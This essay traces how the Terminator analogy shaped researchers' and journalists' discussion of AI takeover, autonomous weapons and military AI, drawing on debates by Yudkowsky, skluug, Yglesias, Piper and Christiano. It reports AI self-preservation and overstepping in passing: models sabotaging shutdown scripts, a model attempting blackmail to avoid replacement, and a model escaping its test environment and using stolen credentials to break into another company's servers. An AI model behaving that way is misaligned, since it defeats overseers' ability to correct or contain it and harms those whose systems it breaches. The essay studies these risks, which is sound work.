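# How fear of the Terminator comparison shaped which AI risks researchers would discuss

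## What is the Terminator comparison, and how could it push a risk out of discussion?

The Terminator comparison means describing or illustrating a danger from artificial intelligence (AI) by referring to the *Terminator* films, their robots or their military computer, Skynet. James Cameron directed the first two films, *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). The second grossed about $520 million, more than any other film of its year. A journalist or a general can now say "Skynet" and expect most people to understand the reference.

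Since the 2000s, people who study the dangers of AI have had to decide how to respond to the Terminator comparison. Some reject it, some use it, and others may have avoided whole subjects because those subjects bring the film to mind. If some did avoid them, the comparison affects more than public relations, because a danger that serious people are embarrassed to discuss will probably get less research and money than it should.

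### The story in the films

The first two Terminator films are mostly chases. In the first, Skynet sends a machine back from 2029 to kill the mother of a future resistance leader, and in the second it sends another to kill the leader himself as a boy. People discussing AI risk mostly draw on the backstory, which the characters explain in a couple of short speeches.

In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains the backstory. In a draft of the screenplay on the website Movie script stuff, he describes a nuclear war that the machines started. A new defence computer was "hooked into everything" and "trusted to run it all". It came to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided to exterminate them. Reese grew up in the ruins, hiding from Hunter Killers, patrol machines built in automated factories.

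The second film adds dates and a reason for trusting the computer. A company called Cyberdyne fits its computers to American stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and perform perfectly. Congress funds Skynet because of that record, and the system goes online on 4 August 1997. "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense," the reprogrammed Terminator explains. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. The humans panic and "try to pull the plug", a line quoted by skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. Skynet fights back by firing missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian reply will destroy its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

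In the story, the military buys a machine that looks like a sensible purchase, the machine turns out to have its own aims, and an attempt to shut it down fails. Nuclear war follows, and robots hunt the survivors. Anyone who worries about one of these steps can find it in the film, and anyone who wants to mock that worry can point to the same scene.

### Three threat models

A threat model specifies who or what would cause harm, by what steps, and to whom. The film combines three threat models that specialists usually treat separately.

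In an AI takeover, an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and takes control from humans. Official documents tend to use the broader term "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it both to AI systems that actively undermine control measures and to people who passively give control away, though only the first is a takeover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), loss of control could occur only if AI systems had capabilities that could seriously undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. The report describes early signs of these capabilities, at levels too low for loss of control, and wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. An AI agent that does office work could in principle meet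 all three conditions without a weapon.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. This definition follows the wording of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), after a person switches the weapon on, its sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, and it applies force when the reading matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, according to a later ICRC statement (2026).

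This definition includes unglamorous weapons such as landmines, the close-in guns that shoot down missiles, and certain "loitering" munitions. An autonomous weapon need not use AI. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use such weapons against objects like incoming missiles, radars and warships, and nearly always with an operator who can step in. Mines are the exception. The ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation, as well as software that only advises a human. Other bodies define the term differently, and the UN's disarmament office says there is no agreed definition, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA).

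Autonomous weapons differ from AI takeover in whose purpose the machine serves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies autonomous weapons as "misuse", where people deliberately cause harm with an AI system that may work exactly as designed, and takeover as "misalignment", where the system's goals depart from human intentions. A navy defending a ship against missiles would probably reject the word "misuse", but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A treaty can restrict what governments deploy, but it does much less about a system whose makers have misjudged what it will do.

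Another risk is that military AI, meaning any military use of AI, causes error or escalation. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on the topic lists logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis and cyber operations alongside weapons and decision-support systems. In this threat model, the software has no hostile goals and its users may be trying to obey the law. A program wrongly recommends a target or wrongly reports that an attack is under way. An officer with little time relies on it, and people die who should not have, or an adversary retaliates for a strike that nobody meant to start. The ICRC attributes the danger of decision-support systems to their unreliability and unpredictability and to human over-reliance on their output.

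Cameron's own fears are closer to this military concern than people might guess from his films' robots. He told Rolling Stone that the danger arises when "you put AI together with weapons systems", including nuclear ones, in an interview covered by The Daily Beast in *James Cameron Says AI May Cause ‘Terminator-Style’ Nuclear Apocalypse*.

The table sets the film's main steps against the three threat models.

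| Part of the film | AI takeover | Autonomous weapons that kill as designed | Military AI that causes error or escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People give a computer control of strategic weapons | Possible route, not required | No; they give up the choice of individual targets | Partly; a human may still formally decide |
| The machine acts on a goal its makers did not intend | Yes | No | No |
| The machine resists shutdown | Yes | No | No |
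| Machines hunt people, with no human choosing each victim | Possible, not required | Yes, when people are the targets | Not required |
| Nuclear war starts before people can stop it | Possible, not required | Not required | Yes, in the worst case |

Time travel and cyborgs with human skin fit in none of the three columns. The columns also overlap in practice. An autonomous weapon can make an error and hit someone its designers never meant it to hit, and it would be easier for an AI system to seize control if armed forces had already automated their weapons.

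### One label for different dangers

People ordinarily make the comparison without separating the three dangers in the columns. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press story from July 2026, applies it to all three. The story begins with an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. "Skynet Day" became shorthand for the date of the break-in. The incident involved no weapon, and its closest parallel in the film, if it has one, is the machine its makers could not contain.

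Kellman and Bahr then turn to Lavender, Israeli software that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. One Reddit user responded to the news with "Skynet is Here". Unlike Skynet, Lavender did not rebel against anyone. The Israeli military says its analysts examine the suggested targets independently, and under the ICRC's definition a tool that advises a human is not an autonomous weapon. The worry is that the analysts rely on Lavender too heavily or that it misjudges people. The same story quotes General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum". He meant weapons that could make life-and-death decisions before anyone had agreed on the rules.

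Denying the comparison is as ambiguous as making it. A researcher who tells an interviewer that the real problem "isn't like *Terminator*" might mean that AI systems will not come to hate us, that the danger has nothing to do with armed robots, or that nobody is about to give a computer control of nuclear missiles. Whether takeover as researchers imagine it differs much from the film is disputed. Even if she is right that it does, listeners who know the film mainly for its robots may conclude that experts consider armed robots a silly thing to worry about, when she only meant to clarify a point about software.

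### Avoiding the image and avoiding the subject

A speaker who fears the comparison can respond in two ways, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

Avoiding the image means leaving out the film's pictures and vocabulary while still discussing the danger. Suppose a civil servant writes a briefing on AI agents that resist shutdown, and the press office puts a chrome skull on the cover. She removes the skull, deletes "Skynet" from page two, and describes an agent that copies itself to a rented server before an engineer can stop it. The minister still learns that an AI system might escape control, and perhaps takes the risk more seriously than he would have with the skull.

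Avoiding the subject means leaving a danger out of discussion entirely because it would remind people of the film. Suppose a foundation officer receives a good proposal to study how drone swarms might choose targets in a city. She expects a trustee to ask whether the foundation is joining the war against the machines, so she moves the proposal to the bottom of the pile, and the next round of grants includes nothing on weapons. The trustees never discuss drone swarms, even though nobody at the foundation has judged them harmless.

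Avoiding the subject is much harder to demonstrate than avoiding the image. The civil servant, who avoids only the image, still leaves a document in which anyone can find the danger. When the foundation officer avoids the subject, the result is a gap that looks the same whatever caused it. Examples of avoiding the image are easy to find, so it is tempting to cite them as proof that people avoided the subject, which they are not.

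Crowding out means that the way people talk, or refuse to talk, about one danger reduces attention to another. It can happen without anyone avoiding a subject on purpose. The researcher in the interview wanted only to protect the case for taking AI takeover seriously, but she may have drawn attention away from autonomous weapons, which she was not thinking about. Conversely, a campaign for a weapons treaty that put menacing robots on its posters might make takeover sound like more of the same science fiction. And if newspapers covered AI danger only as a rebellious Skynet, they might leave out faulty targeting software. Evidence is needed to show whether any of these possible mechanisms has operated, and how strongly.

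### What evidence of crowding out would look like

The claim most directly about weapons is that fear of the film's imagery drove serious people away from autonomous weapons and military AI. If it is true, there should be four kinds of evidence for it.

If fear of the Terminator comparison pushed a risk out of discussion, we should find that people dropped the subject. Silence alone is weak evidence, because any small field leaves most dangers unstudied, and a researcher who never considered military AI was not frightened off it. A cancelled workshop or a chapter on weapons that disappeared between drafts would be much better evidence. Without something like that, we would need a comparison showing that the field neglected weapons while it took up other topics of similar size and difficulty.

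Researchers who avoided a subject should have given ridicule as the reason. People seldom write down that they were embarrassed, so a lack of such statements counts only a little against the claim. A plain statement from the time counts a good deal in its favour, and a recollection years later counts for less. The statement also has to be about the subject itself. "Please don't put a robot on my article" is a complaint about an image, and even many such complaints would not show that anybody stopped working on weapons.

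If embarrassment had kept researchers away from military subjects, work on those subjects should have picked up as the embarrassment eased. In July 2026 Kellman and Bahr wrote that Skynet "looks more like a forecast", which suggests that the film had become less embarrassing, at least in discussions of rogue AI. But over the same years AI systems were improving and armies were adopting them. Either change would draw researchers in on its own, so a revival of interest is consistent with the claim that embarrassment had held them back but doesn't prove it.

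Finally, no other cause should explain the neglect better. I expect this condition to determine whether most claims of crowding out hold up.

 

Several explanations other than fear of the Terminator comparison are plausible. Researchers may have left autonomous weapons to the disarmament groups already working on them. Those mainly concerned with human extinction may have judged that autonomous weapons, however cruel, would kill too few people to be their top priority. Military secrecy also makes these systems hard for outsiders to study, and funders and employers have their own preferences about what researchers work on.

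Looking at which subjects researchers neglected can help separate these causes from fear of the film. Embarrassment should deter researchers most from subjects that resemble the film, such as robots that hunt people or a computer that controls missiles. It should deter them much less from military AI that resembles office work, such as a program that sorts intelligence reports or schedules supplies. If researchers neglected both kinds of subject equally, secrecy or a division of labour is the likelier explanation. Fear of the film becomes a serious possibility if they wrote freely about logistics and targeting software and avoided only the robots.

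## Why did people worried about AI takeover disown the film, and were they right?

People who worry about AI takeover have had the most trouble with the Terminator comparison, because Skynet is closer to their threat model than to the other two. When an interviewer raised the film, the best-known of them usually replied that the real danger was nothing like it. One of their favourite reasons, that Skynet hates humanity and a real AI system would not, rests on a faulty memory of the film, though some of their other reasons were better.

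### The Singularity Institute and the film releases

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was among the first organisations to treat AI takeover as a research problem. It was happy to use Hollywood for publicity. On 15 July 2004, the day before *I, Robot* opened, the institute announced a website called "3 Laws Unsafe". In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, executive director Tyler Emerson (2004) called the film's release "a wonderful chance to engage more people". The film drew on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules meant to keep robots from harming humans. The website would offer articles, weekly polls and a reading list on the problems with those rules. The institute planned to correct the mistaken idea of how to make AI safe that many people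 would take from the film.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, was less comfortable when other people brought up films. He complained in 2007 that more than half the time he introduced the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he heard about was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* is the most careful argument anyone at the institute made against the comparison, and very little of it is about the risk of looking silly.

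Yudkowsky began with the needs of storytellers. He quoted the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had observed in 2002 that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more likely than heroes beating an army of robots. Yudkowsky thought that correcting for this bias would not be enough, because a story follows a single line of events in full detail and its author can never write "I don't know".

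He then argued that most of the work of answering an open question goes into deciding which possibilities deserve attention. He measured this in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. A scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* might start at odds of 1 to 2^100. It takes 98 bits to raise those odds to 1 to 4, where the scenario starts to deserve attention, and only a few more to make it nearly certain. Someone who begins by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" is treating the scenario as worth considering without having those 98 bits of evidence.

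Films also influence which questions people ask about AI. Robot armies lead people to ask who will win the war, but Yudkowsky wanted them to ask how many kinds of artificial mind are possible and what anyone could do in advance. He noticed that people treat a film they do not believe as a kind of historical precedent. They ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if the war had happened on another planet. He admitted doing the same with a character from a Vernor Vinge novel.

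This argument is good but narrow. It counts against starting from the film, and equally against feeling reassured because the humans win. It gives no reason to think the film's account is false. Someone who already worried about takeover for other reasons could point out the resemblance without committing the fallacy.

In his essay, Yudkowsky contrasted the robot armies with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that wins all at once using nanotechnology and so has no need for armies. He may have been wrong, but this was a judgement about how takeover would happen, and a researcher who held it would have neglected robot soldiers even if James Cameron had never made The Terminator.

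His colleagues kept using film releases for publicity. In 2009 Michael Anissimov, who had been the institute's advocacy director in 2004, put up a website called "Terminator Salvation: Preventing Skynet" to go with the fourth film in the series. It carried essays on how to make AI friendly to humans, including an old one by Yudkowsky. In *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Roko (2009) called the link with fiction "probably unhelpful" but the publicity "probably worth it". Commenters were divided. One worried that the cause would get a reputation for attracting "nut jobs" and lose the rational people it needed. Another predicted that funding agencies would hear "don't build Skynet" and answer that they weren't funding Skynet. The second objection seems better, because the name makes the danger sound like a particular product that somebody would have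 to order.

P. W. Singer, a specialist in military robotics, discussed the same film on the same day as Roko. In *Gaming the Robot Revolution* (2009), he wrote that it touched on "some very real trends in modern military technology". In May 2009, then, Singer was using *Terminator Salvation* to introduce real military robots while Roko was using it to introduce AI takeover. Each chose the part of the film that matched his own work, which looks more like a division of labour than fear of the subject.

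Journalists tended to turn any account of machine goals into a story about robots. An interviewee told the science site EarthSky (2009) that a superintelligent machine could achieve any goal it had, so its goals had better be friendly to humans. The writer concluded, "So I worry about robot wars in advance." Gizmodo's *Give $1 to Stop Terminators. Seriously*, a sympathetic appeal for donations, joked that readers who kept their dollar would be first to run through Skynet's front door in a vest full of dynamite. The institute then had eight full-time staff and a budget of under $1 million, so it probably could not be selective about free publicity.

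But the film also gave established scientists a reason to reassure the public. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, suggested outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, read this as an attempt to calm fears raised by films such as *The Terminator*, and objected that the threat was real. Anyone at the institute who wanted those scientists to listen now had a reason to distance it from Skynet.

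### Malevolent robots in the newspapers

Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Cambridge founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk then took up the subject, and newspapers covered it heavily.

Amnon Eden worked at the Sapience Project, a London think tank whose board included Anders Sandberg of the Oxford institute. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), he complained about that coverage, citing news outlets' talk of a "robot uprising" and a trend for articles with "Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face". He thought the pictures did real damage. Critics would attack the plot of a film and then attribute that plot to researchers who had explicitly rejected it. An American think tank had even called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden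 wrote the report mainly to show that the debate was legitimate.

Eden separated two meanings of "singularity". In the scientific hypothesis, it is a turning point, perhaps around 2045, when accelerating progress produces intelligence far beyond ours and the future stops being predictable. In the "pulp" version, humans struggle to survive against an army of hostile robots. Eden said the two differ in motive, because pulp machines are malevolent while the machines in the scientific literature are indifferent to us. A superintelligence might destroy a city as casually as road builders destroy an anthill. Similarly, he pointed out, humans keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they wish to enslave the species, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to.

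The distinction is sound, but Eden misapplied it to Skynet. He called Skynet malevolent and praised *2001: A Space Odyssey* for its subtler and more rational AI. Yet HAL, the computer in *2001*, turns on its crew because they discuss switching it off, and Skynet attacks in *Terminator 2* for the same reason. Eden himself cited theorists who expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. Yudkowsky had described the *Terminator* films more accurately in 2001, when he remarked that their enemy machines did not have enough personality to be evil Hollywood AIs.

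Eden wanted to be rid of Skynet but still discussed killer robots in his report. He quoted at length from a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, including its warning that they would be cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators. He used weapons only to illustrate his argument that AI is dangerous in the way any powerful technology is. Still, he would hardly have chosen that illustration for a report meant to make the field respectable if he had feared discussing weapons.

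### "A deep loathing for humanity"

By 2018 the denial had become routine. skluug, who later made the case for the film, quotes an exchange from that year in which the writer and podcaster Sam Harris interviewed Yudkowsky. Harris wanted to "close the door" on what he called a cartoon fear, in which AI systems spontaneously turn malicious and armies of robots attack. He conceded that such armies could come about, but said the concern was alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what its makers intended. Yudkowsky replied that people on all sides were "annoyed with the journalists" who illustrated every article on the subject with the Terminator. He added that nobody sane thought computer chips would disobey physics and acquire a desire to be nasty.

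Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who covers AI risk, gave a franker reason for disowning the film on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021. When the host, Matthew Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the danger was real, Piper said AI risk did not look much like the film. She said work on the subject had been "sort of damaged" by stories in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with their guns, because people who had those stories in mind would naturally find the subject ridiculous. She suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison.

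Piper made it very clear that ridicule was the reason for refusing the comparison. She avoided the image but not the subject of AI risk, which she had come on the programme to discuss and went on discussing. She mentioned guns only as part of the silly story. A listener could have concluded that armed machines were a fantasy, though she said nothing about the weapons that armies were actually buying.

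### Skynet's motive

In 2022 skluug replied to Piper with an argument that needs only two premises: people may eventually create AI more powerful than human beings, and that AI may not share human goals. Both premises are at least plausible, and skluug thought they explained why researchers worry and why screenwriters keep writing the story. Skluug would have answered yes to Yglesias's question, except for the time travel.

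Neither of the speeches about Skynet's origin mentions hatred, so skluug could answer the obvious objection, that Skynet acts from hatred, by quoting the script. Yglesias had played a clip containing the speech about pulling the plug just before Piper spoke of loathing. The speeches describe something close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals would give an AI system the same intermediate reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and remove whoever might interfere. A system with a harmless goal could therefore become dangerous, because it cannot achieve the goal once someone has turned it off.

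I think skluug is right about the film on this point, but the films fit the theory a little less closely than skluug suggests. The first never explains why Skynet came to see its own side as a threat. In the second, the trouble starts when the machine becomes "self-aware", which the researchers' argument does not require. A program can work out, without being aware of anything, that being shut down would prevent it from finishing a task. In tests of recent models, some sabotaged their own shutdown scripts when told that they would be switched off, according to Vice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried in a test to blackmail an engineer when it learned that it would be replaced. Researchers at Palisade, a group that studies such behaviour, used "survival drive" to mean a tendency to keep going in order to complete the assigned task. These are small events in artificial settings, but they look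 more like the plug scene than anything in the history of Philip Morris.

### Time travel, fair fights and sounding crazy

People who ask whether AI risk is "like *Terminator*" want to know whether machines might wipe us out. They aren't asking about cyborgs from the future. Most of the film is about one, and skluug readily granted that this part is absurd.

The film's treatment of superintelligence is a harder problem for skluug. Skynet is supposed to be "a new order of intelligence", yet its war with the humans is roughly even and its machines never do anything especially clever, because otherwise there would be no film. skluug concluded that the honest description of AI risk is "worse than *Terminator*", which doesn't help the case of people who say that it isn't like *Terminator*.

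Several readers of the post went further, pointing out that the films spend hours on humans winning physical fights against robots and only minutes on the origin of Skynet. An audience may conclude that the danger lies in robot bodies and that brave people could beat them. One reader wrote that the risk comes from intelligence itself, and that nobody makes AI safer by avoiding the particular mistakes that characters make in a film. In a second post, skluug admitted that the first had not dealt with the robots. Skluug now argued that any single route to takeover is unlikely, and humanoid soldiers are an especially unlikely one, but that people can at least picture them, whereas they might remember nothing from a comparison to Philip Morris.

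The best argument for disowning the film is that a comparison can be right about an AI's motive and still suggest the wrong precautions. Someone who learned about takeover from *The Terminator* will want to keep AI out of robots and away from missiles, which are both sensible policies, but may see no problem with giving an office agent access to every server in the company.

Another motive was the fear of sounding crazy, which skluug suspected was the real reason for most of the denials. People find the film silly, so advocates who don't want AI risk to seem silly say that it is not like the film. skluug called this "fundamentally dishonest". It was also short-sighted, because much of what people find silly in the film is the idea of a machine exterminating humanity. An advocate who denies the resemblance and then describes that same idea will confuse the audience. skluug contrasted this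 with the approach of asteroid impact researchers. According to the philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out at about the time these researchers were winning political support, and the films did them no harm.

After the comments, skluug withdrew the charge of dishonesty in the second post as too idealistic. Whether one thing is "like" another is partly a matter of judgement, and many people hear about AI risk when nobody has time to explain which parts of a film they mean.

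### Engineers, officials and everyone else

Much of the remaining disagreement was about the audience. One reader argued that the important audiences at the time were machine-learning engineers and policy officials, many of them already sceptical. Busy people decide quickly whether an idea deserves their attention, and if they hear "like *Terminator*", they may suspect that the speaker got the worry from a film. But in another reader's experience, the film made the danger feel real to people who would otherwise have treated it as an abstract puzzle, and they easily set aside the cyborgs. He had only recently watched *Terminator 2*, and was embarrassed to realise that he had been repeating other people's complaints about Skynet without knowing what it was.

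skluug was thinking of the general public. If making AI safe turned out to need public money on the scale of green-energy subsidies or the Apollo programme, then ordinary voters would have to understand the problem. Even specialists need a short version, skluug added, because some hesitate to enter a field that they cannot explain to their families. But skluug also conceded that public concern about climate change came after the experts had agreed, and the experts on AI had not. A reader suggested testing the messages on actual audiences, as a marketing firm would. The rest of the discussion ran on anecdotes, so neither side could really show that the comparison helped or hurt.

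Yglesias was never happy with Piper's answer, and in April 2022 he sided with skluug in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He thought most people had seen the films once, long ago, and mainly remembered Schwarzenegger getting into fights. If he told them that AI risk was like *The Terminator*, they would picture an android in a leather jacket with a shotgun and think he was an idiot. The part relevant to AI risk happens off screen, when Skynet launches the missiles. Once people understood that, he thought, the films were a good introduction for those who would never read *Superintelligence*.

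One of his arguments is weak. He cited a BBC article in which researchers who saw no danger in AI complained about the *Terminator* films, and took their annoyance as good evidence that worried researchers should embrace the films. But two opposed camps can both have good reasons to dislike a film. His objection to the article's claim that AI could not yet control a body is stronger, because Skynet does its damage with missiles, which a computer can obviously fire.

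Yglesias also brought the military back into the discussion. In *Terminator 2* Sarah Connor tries to save the world by destroying the research behind Skynet, but in the third film we learn that she only delayed it. He found this realistic because the American military competes with those of Russia and China, and none of them will stop. He wrote that states in that position will insist on having AI systems that can help them kill people, and that a country that banned the research would be disarming unilaterally. Piper's comparison to Philip Morris is also realistic, but it describes a company with bad incentives and leaves out the military arms race that the film includes.

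Yglesias defended only part of the comparison with the film. He wrote a sample party conversation for an AI safety researcher, who begins by saying that nobody is worried about androids shooting people in the streets. Yglesias thus dismissed the same part of the film as the people who rejected the comparison, and that was the part closest to autonomous weapons. He was also not sure that it mattered whether the general public understood AI risk.

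### The Vox article and the meaning of "influence"

Avoiding the film's image can change what readers learn about the danger, and an article in Vox is the best-documented example. In March 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published *What failure looks like*, a long post that many of his colleagues still treat as a standard account of how AI might go wrong. He offered it as an alternative to the "stereotyped image of AI catastrophe", in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else (Christiano, 2019).

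*What failure looks like* has two parts. In Part I, machine learning makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Things that are hard to measure suffer, and society slowly loses control of its direction. In Part II, training produces AI systems that try to expand their own influence, much as competition in nature or in a market favours whatever spreads. These systems behave well for as long as it benefits them. They may eventually dominate, and a sudden breakdown follows. Christiano called the two endings "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

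Dylan Matthews reported on the post for Vox under the headline "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Using long quotations, skluug shows that Matthews took influence to mean influence over people. His examples were a start-up that needs to win over investors and a campaigner who needs to win over members of Congress. His version of Part II ends with society collapsed and the machines that caused the collapse still giving persuasive advice, without having taken command of any soldiers or weapons.

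Christiano had meant something much broader by "influence". When a reader pointed out the problem, he agreed that Vox had made a mistake and wrote that he was including "controls the military" as a central example. He took part of the blame because the word "influence" probably gives people the wrong idea. He also remarked that Part II "really is more like Terminator", so the article's contrast with the film was wrong for half of the material.

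Christiano wrote that he was "not sure which way the causality goes here." Matthews might have misread Part II and then chosen a headline to match. Or he might have settled on the contrast with the film first, perhaps because Part I had inspired the article, and then described Part II to fit.

Some details support the idea that the contrast came first. According to skluug, the article also got the film wrong, describing Skynet as deliberately built by humans to slaughter people. So Matthews's mistakes about the film and the theory both exaggerated the difference between them, which helped the headline. But ordinary error explains the mistakes almost as well. Someone who was evidently Matthews replied under skluug's post, admitting that he had not seen *The Terminator* in a while and promising to be clearer about "influence" in future. The word was ambiguous, and the post had few concrete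 examples to correct a wrong guess.

The reader who raised the problem criticized Christiano as well as Vox. The reader said Christiano's phrasing led people to think that his scenarios involved no robot armies, when AI systems would in fact end up controlling whatever military force mattered. Christiano accepted that he had miscommunicated the end state but defended his emphasis. He argued that by the time robot armies are killing people, the chance to prevent it has long gone, and that humanity would be in trouble with or without a literal army. He also thought that picturing killer robots leads people to underestimate the technical problem, because they imagine that the task is to stop an AI from killing anyone, which he considered one of the easier things to specify.

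The military therefore disappeared from the story in two stages. Christiano played it down because he wanted readers to look at an earlier point in the chain of events, and Matthews then removed it, either by accident or to contrast the story with the film. If he did it for the contrast, this is a real instance of crowding out, because a writer left out part of the danger to reject the film's image. However, this is one article, and the omitted part was a step in an AI takeover. Nothing in the episode suggests that anyone had stopped studying autonomous weapons.

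### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

People worried about AI takeover mostly no longer want to sound moderate. On 1 April 2022, in the same spring as the posts by skluug and Yglesias, Yudkowsky announced, supposedly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. Kraus (2025) recalls this at the start of *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book Yudkowsky later wrote with Nate Soares. They titled the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, clearly without trying to avoid sounding like a film.

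Employees of AI companies have become just as blunt. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to pace the development of the most advanced AI together, and wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Franzen (2026) reports all three statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, and in his account none of the three speakers relies on the film or disowns it. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, also did neither when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July and other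 people were talking about Skynet. Kellman and Bahr report that he told his team to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident".

Sceptics now do much to keep the comparison in use. The headline of a September op-ed, R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), responds to Coxon's warning by denying a claim about robots that he had not made. In *Will AI destroy humanity?*, the columnist Rich Lowry (2026) uses the films to argue that apocalyptic scenarios are implausible. People in the films give Skynet control of nuclear weapons, and he reasons that nobody will be foolish enough to do this because everyone has seen how it ends.

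Lowry's argument is a fair reason for optimism about one route to disaster. But Coxon, whom he quotes, had warned about systems that "can hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", and such a system would not need to be given weapons. The model that entered Hugging Face used stolen credentials. Lowry's argument makes the mistake that skluug's critics had predicted, which is to treat the film's route to catastrophe as the only one and feel safe once it is closed. This suggests that the people who disowned the film were right to worry about how audiences would understand it, but also that disowning it achieved little, since Lowry invoked Skynet anyway.

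Franzen, a sceptic of another kind, worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people, which could happen even if AI did what it was told. VentureBeat still illustrated his article with an AI-generated picture of a robot staring at knives.

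## What did guides for journalists say about robot pictures, and did they mention weapons?

When VentureBeat put a picture of a robot staring at knives above Franzen's article, researchers had been asking journalists for more than ten years to stop using such pictures. Several groups put this request into written advice. That advice could also have led reporters to see armed machines themselves, as well as pictures of them, as a cliché.

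### The advice and the reasons for it

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on AI safety. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter "remarkably even-handed" and attacked news outlets' headlines about it. One of the people behind the letter complained on the website Edge that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI "without a picture of a gun-toting robot" because fear brings in advertising money.

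The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction for general readers, is dated 14 November 2015 in the institute's *Our content* archive and has been updated since. In it, the institute mocks articles about the rise of the robots, with their "evil-looking robot carrying a weapon", for summing up exactly the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. Readers of such articles come to believe that a dangerous AI would have to be conscious, evil and in a robot's body. The institute answers that a heat-seeking missile has a goal without feeling anything, and that a superhuman AI could do harm with only an internet connection, for instance by paying people who don't know what they are working on.

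Yet the same introduction lists autonomous weapons first of the two most likely ways for AI to become dangerous. Designers would make these weapons very hard to switch off, so that an enemy could not disable them, and humans "could plausibly lose control". This is rather close to the scene in *Terminator 2* where the humans try to pull the plug. The institute was mocking the picture while warning about armed machines. But it also published the myths separately, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. That page has the joke about the armed robot in the middle and mentions autonomous weapons just once, near the end, in a list of questions on which experts really disagree, so a hurried reporter who read only that page could easily remember the joke and miss the question about weapons.

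The website AI Myths corrects misconceptions about AI, and its page *AI = shiny humanoid robots* gives journalists "one simple rule". If an article isn't explicitly about humanoid robots, it shouldn't have a picture of one. The examples include R2-D2 from *Star Wars* above an article on small businesses, and robots using calculators or stethoscopes for no apparent reason. Some of the objections are about misinformation, since most AI is just software. Others are about taste and prejudice, since the robots are nearly always white and many have breasts. The page mentions weapons once, conceding that there are "many more serious problems with robots", such as the one taken up by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but that bad pictures are easier to fix.

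Dihal and Duarte (2023), in *Better Images of AI*, wrote the most thorough guide, after roundtables and workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media, research and the arts. They advise against science fiction references, white robots, glowing brains, descending code and the colour blue. They say a good picture shows what the technology can do "and nothing more", includes the people who make or use it, and fits the particular kind of AI in the story. Often the story needs no picture of AI, and one about farming can show a farm. They argue that people who misunderstand what AI is cannot argue for how society should use it, and that pictures of robots that seem to act on their own hide the responsibility of their makers. On weapons, they write that pictures of androids with guns make people afraid of AI in general and "mislead audiences' expectations of what lethal autonomous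 weapons look like".

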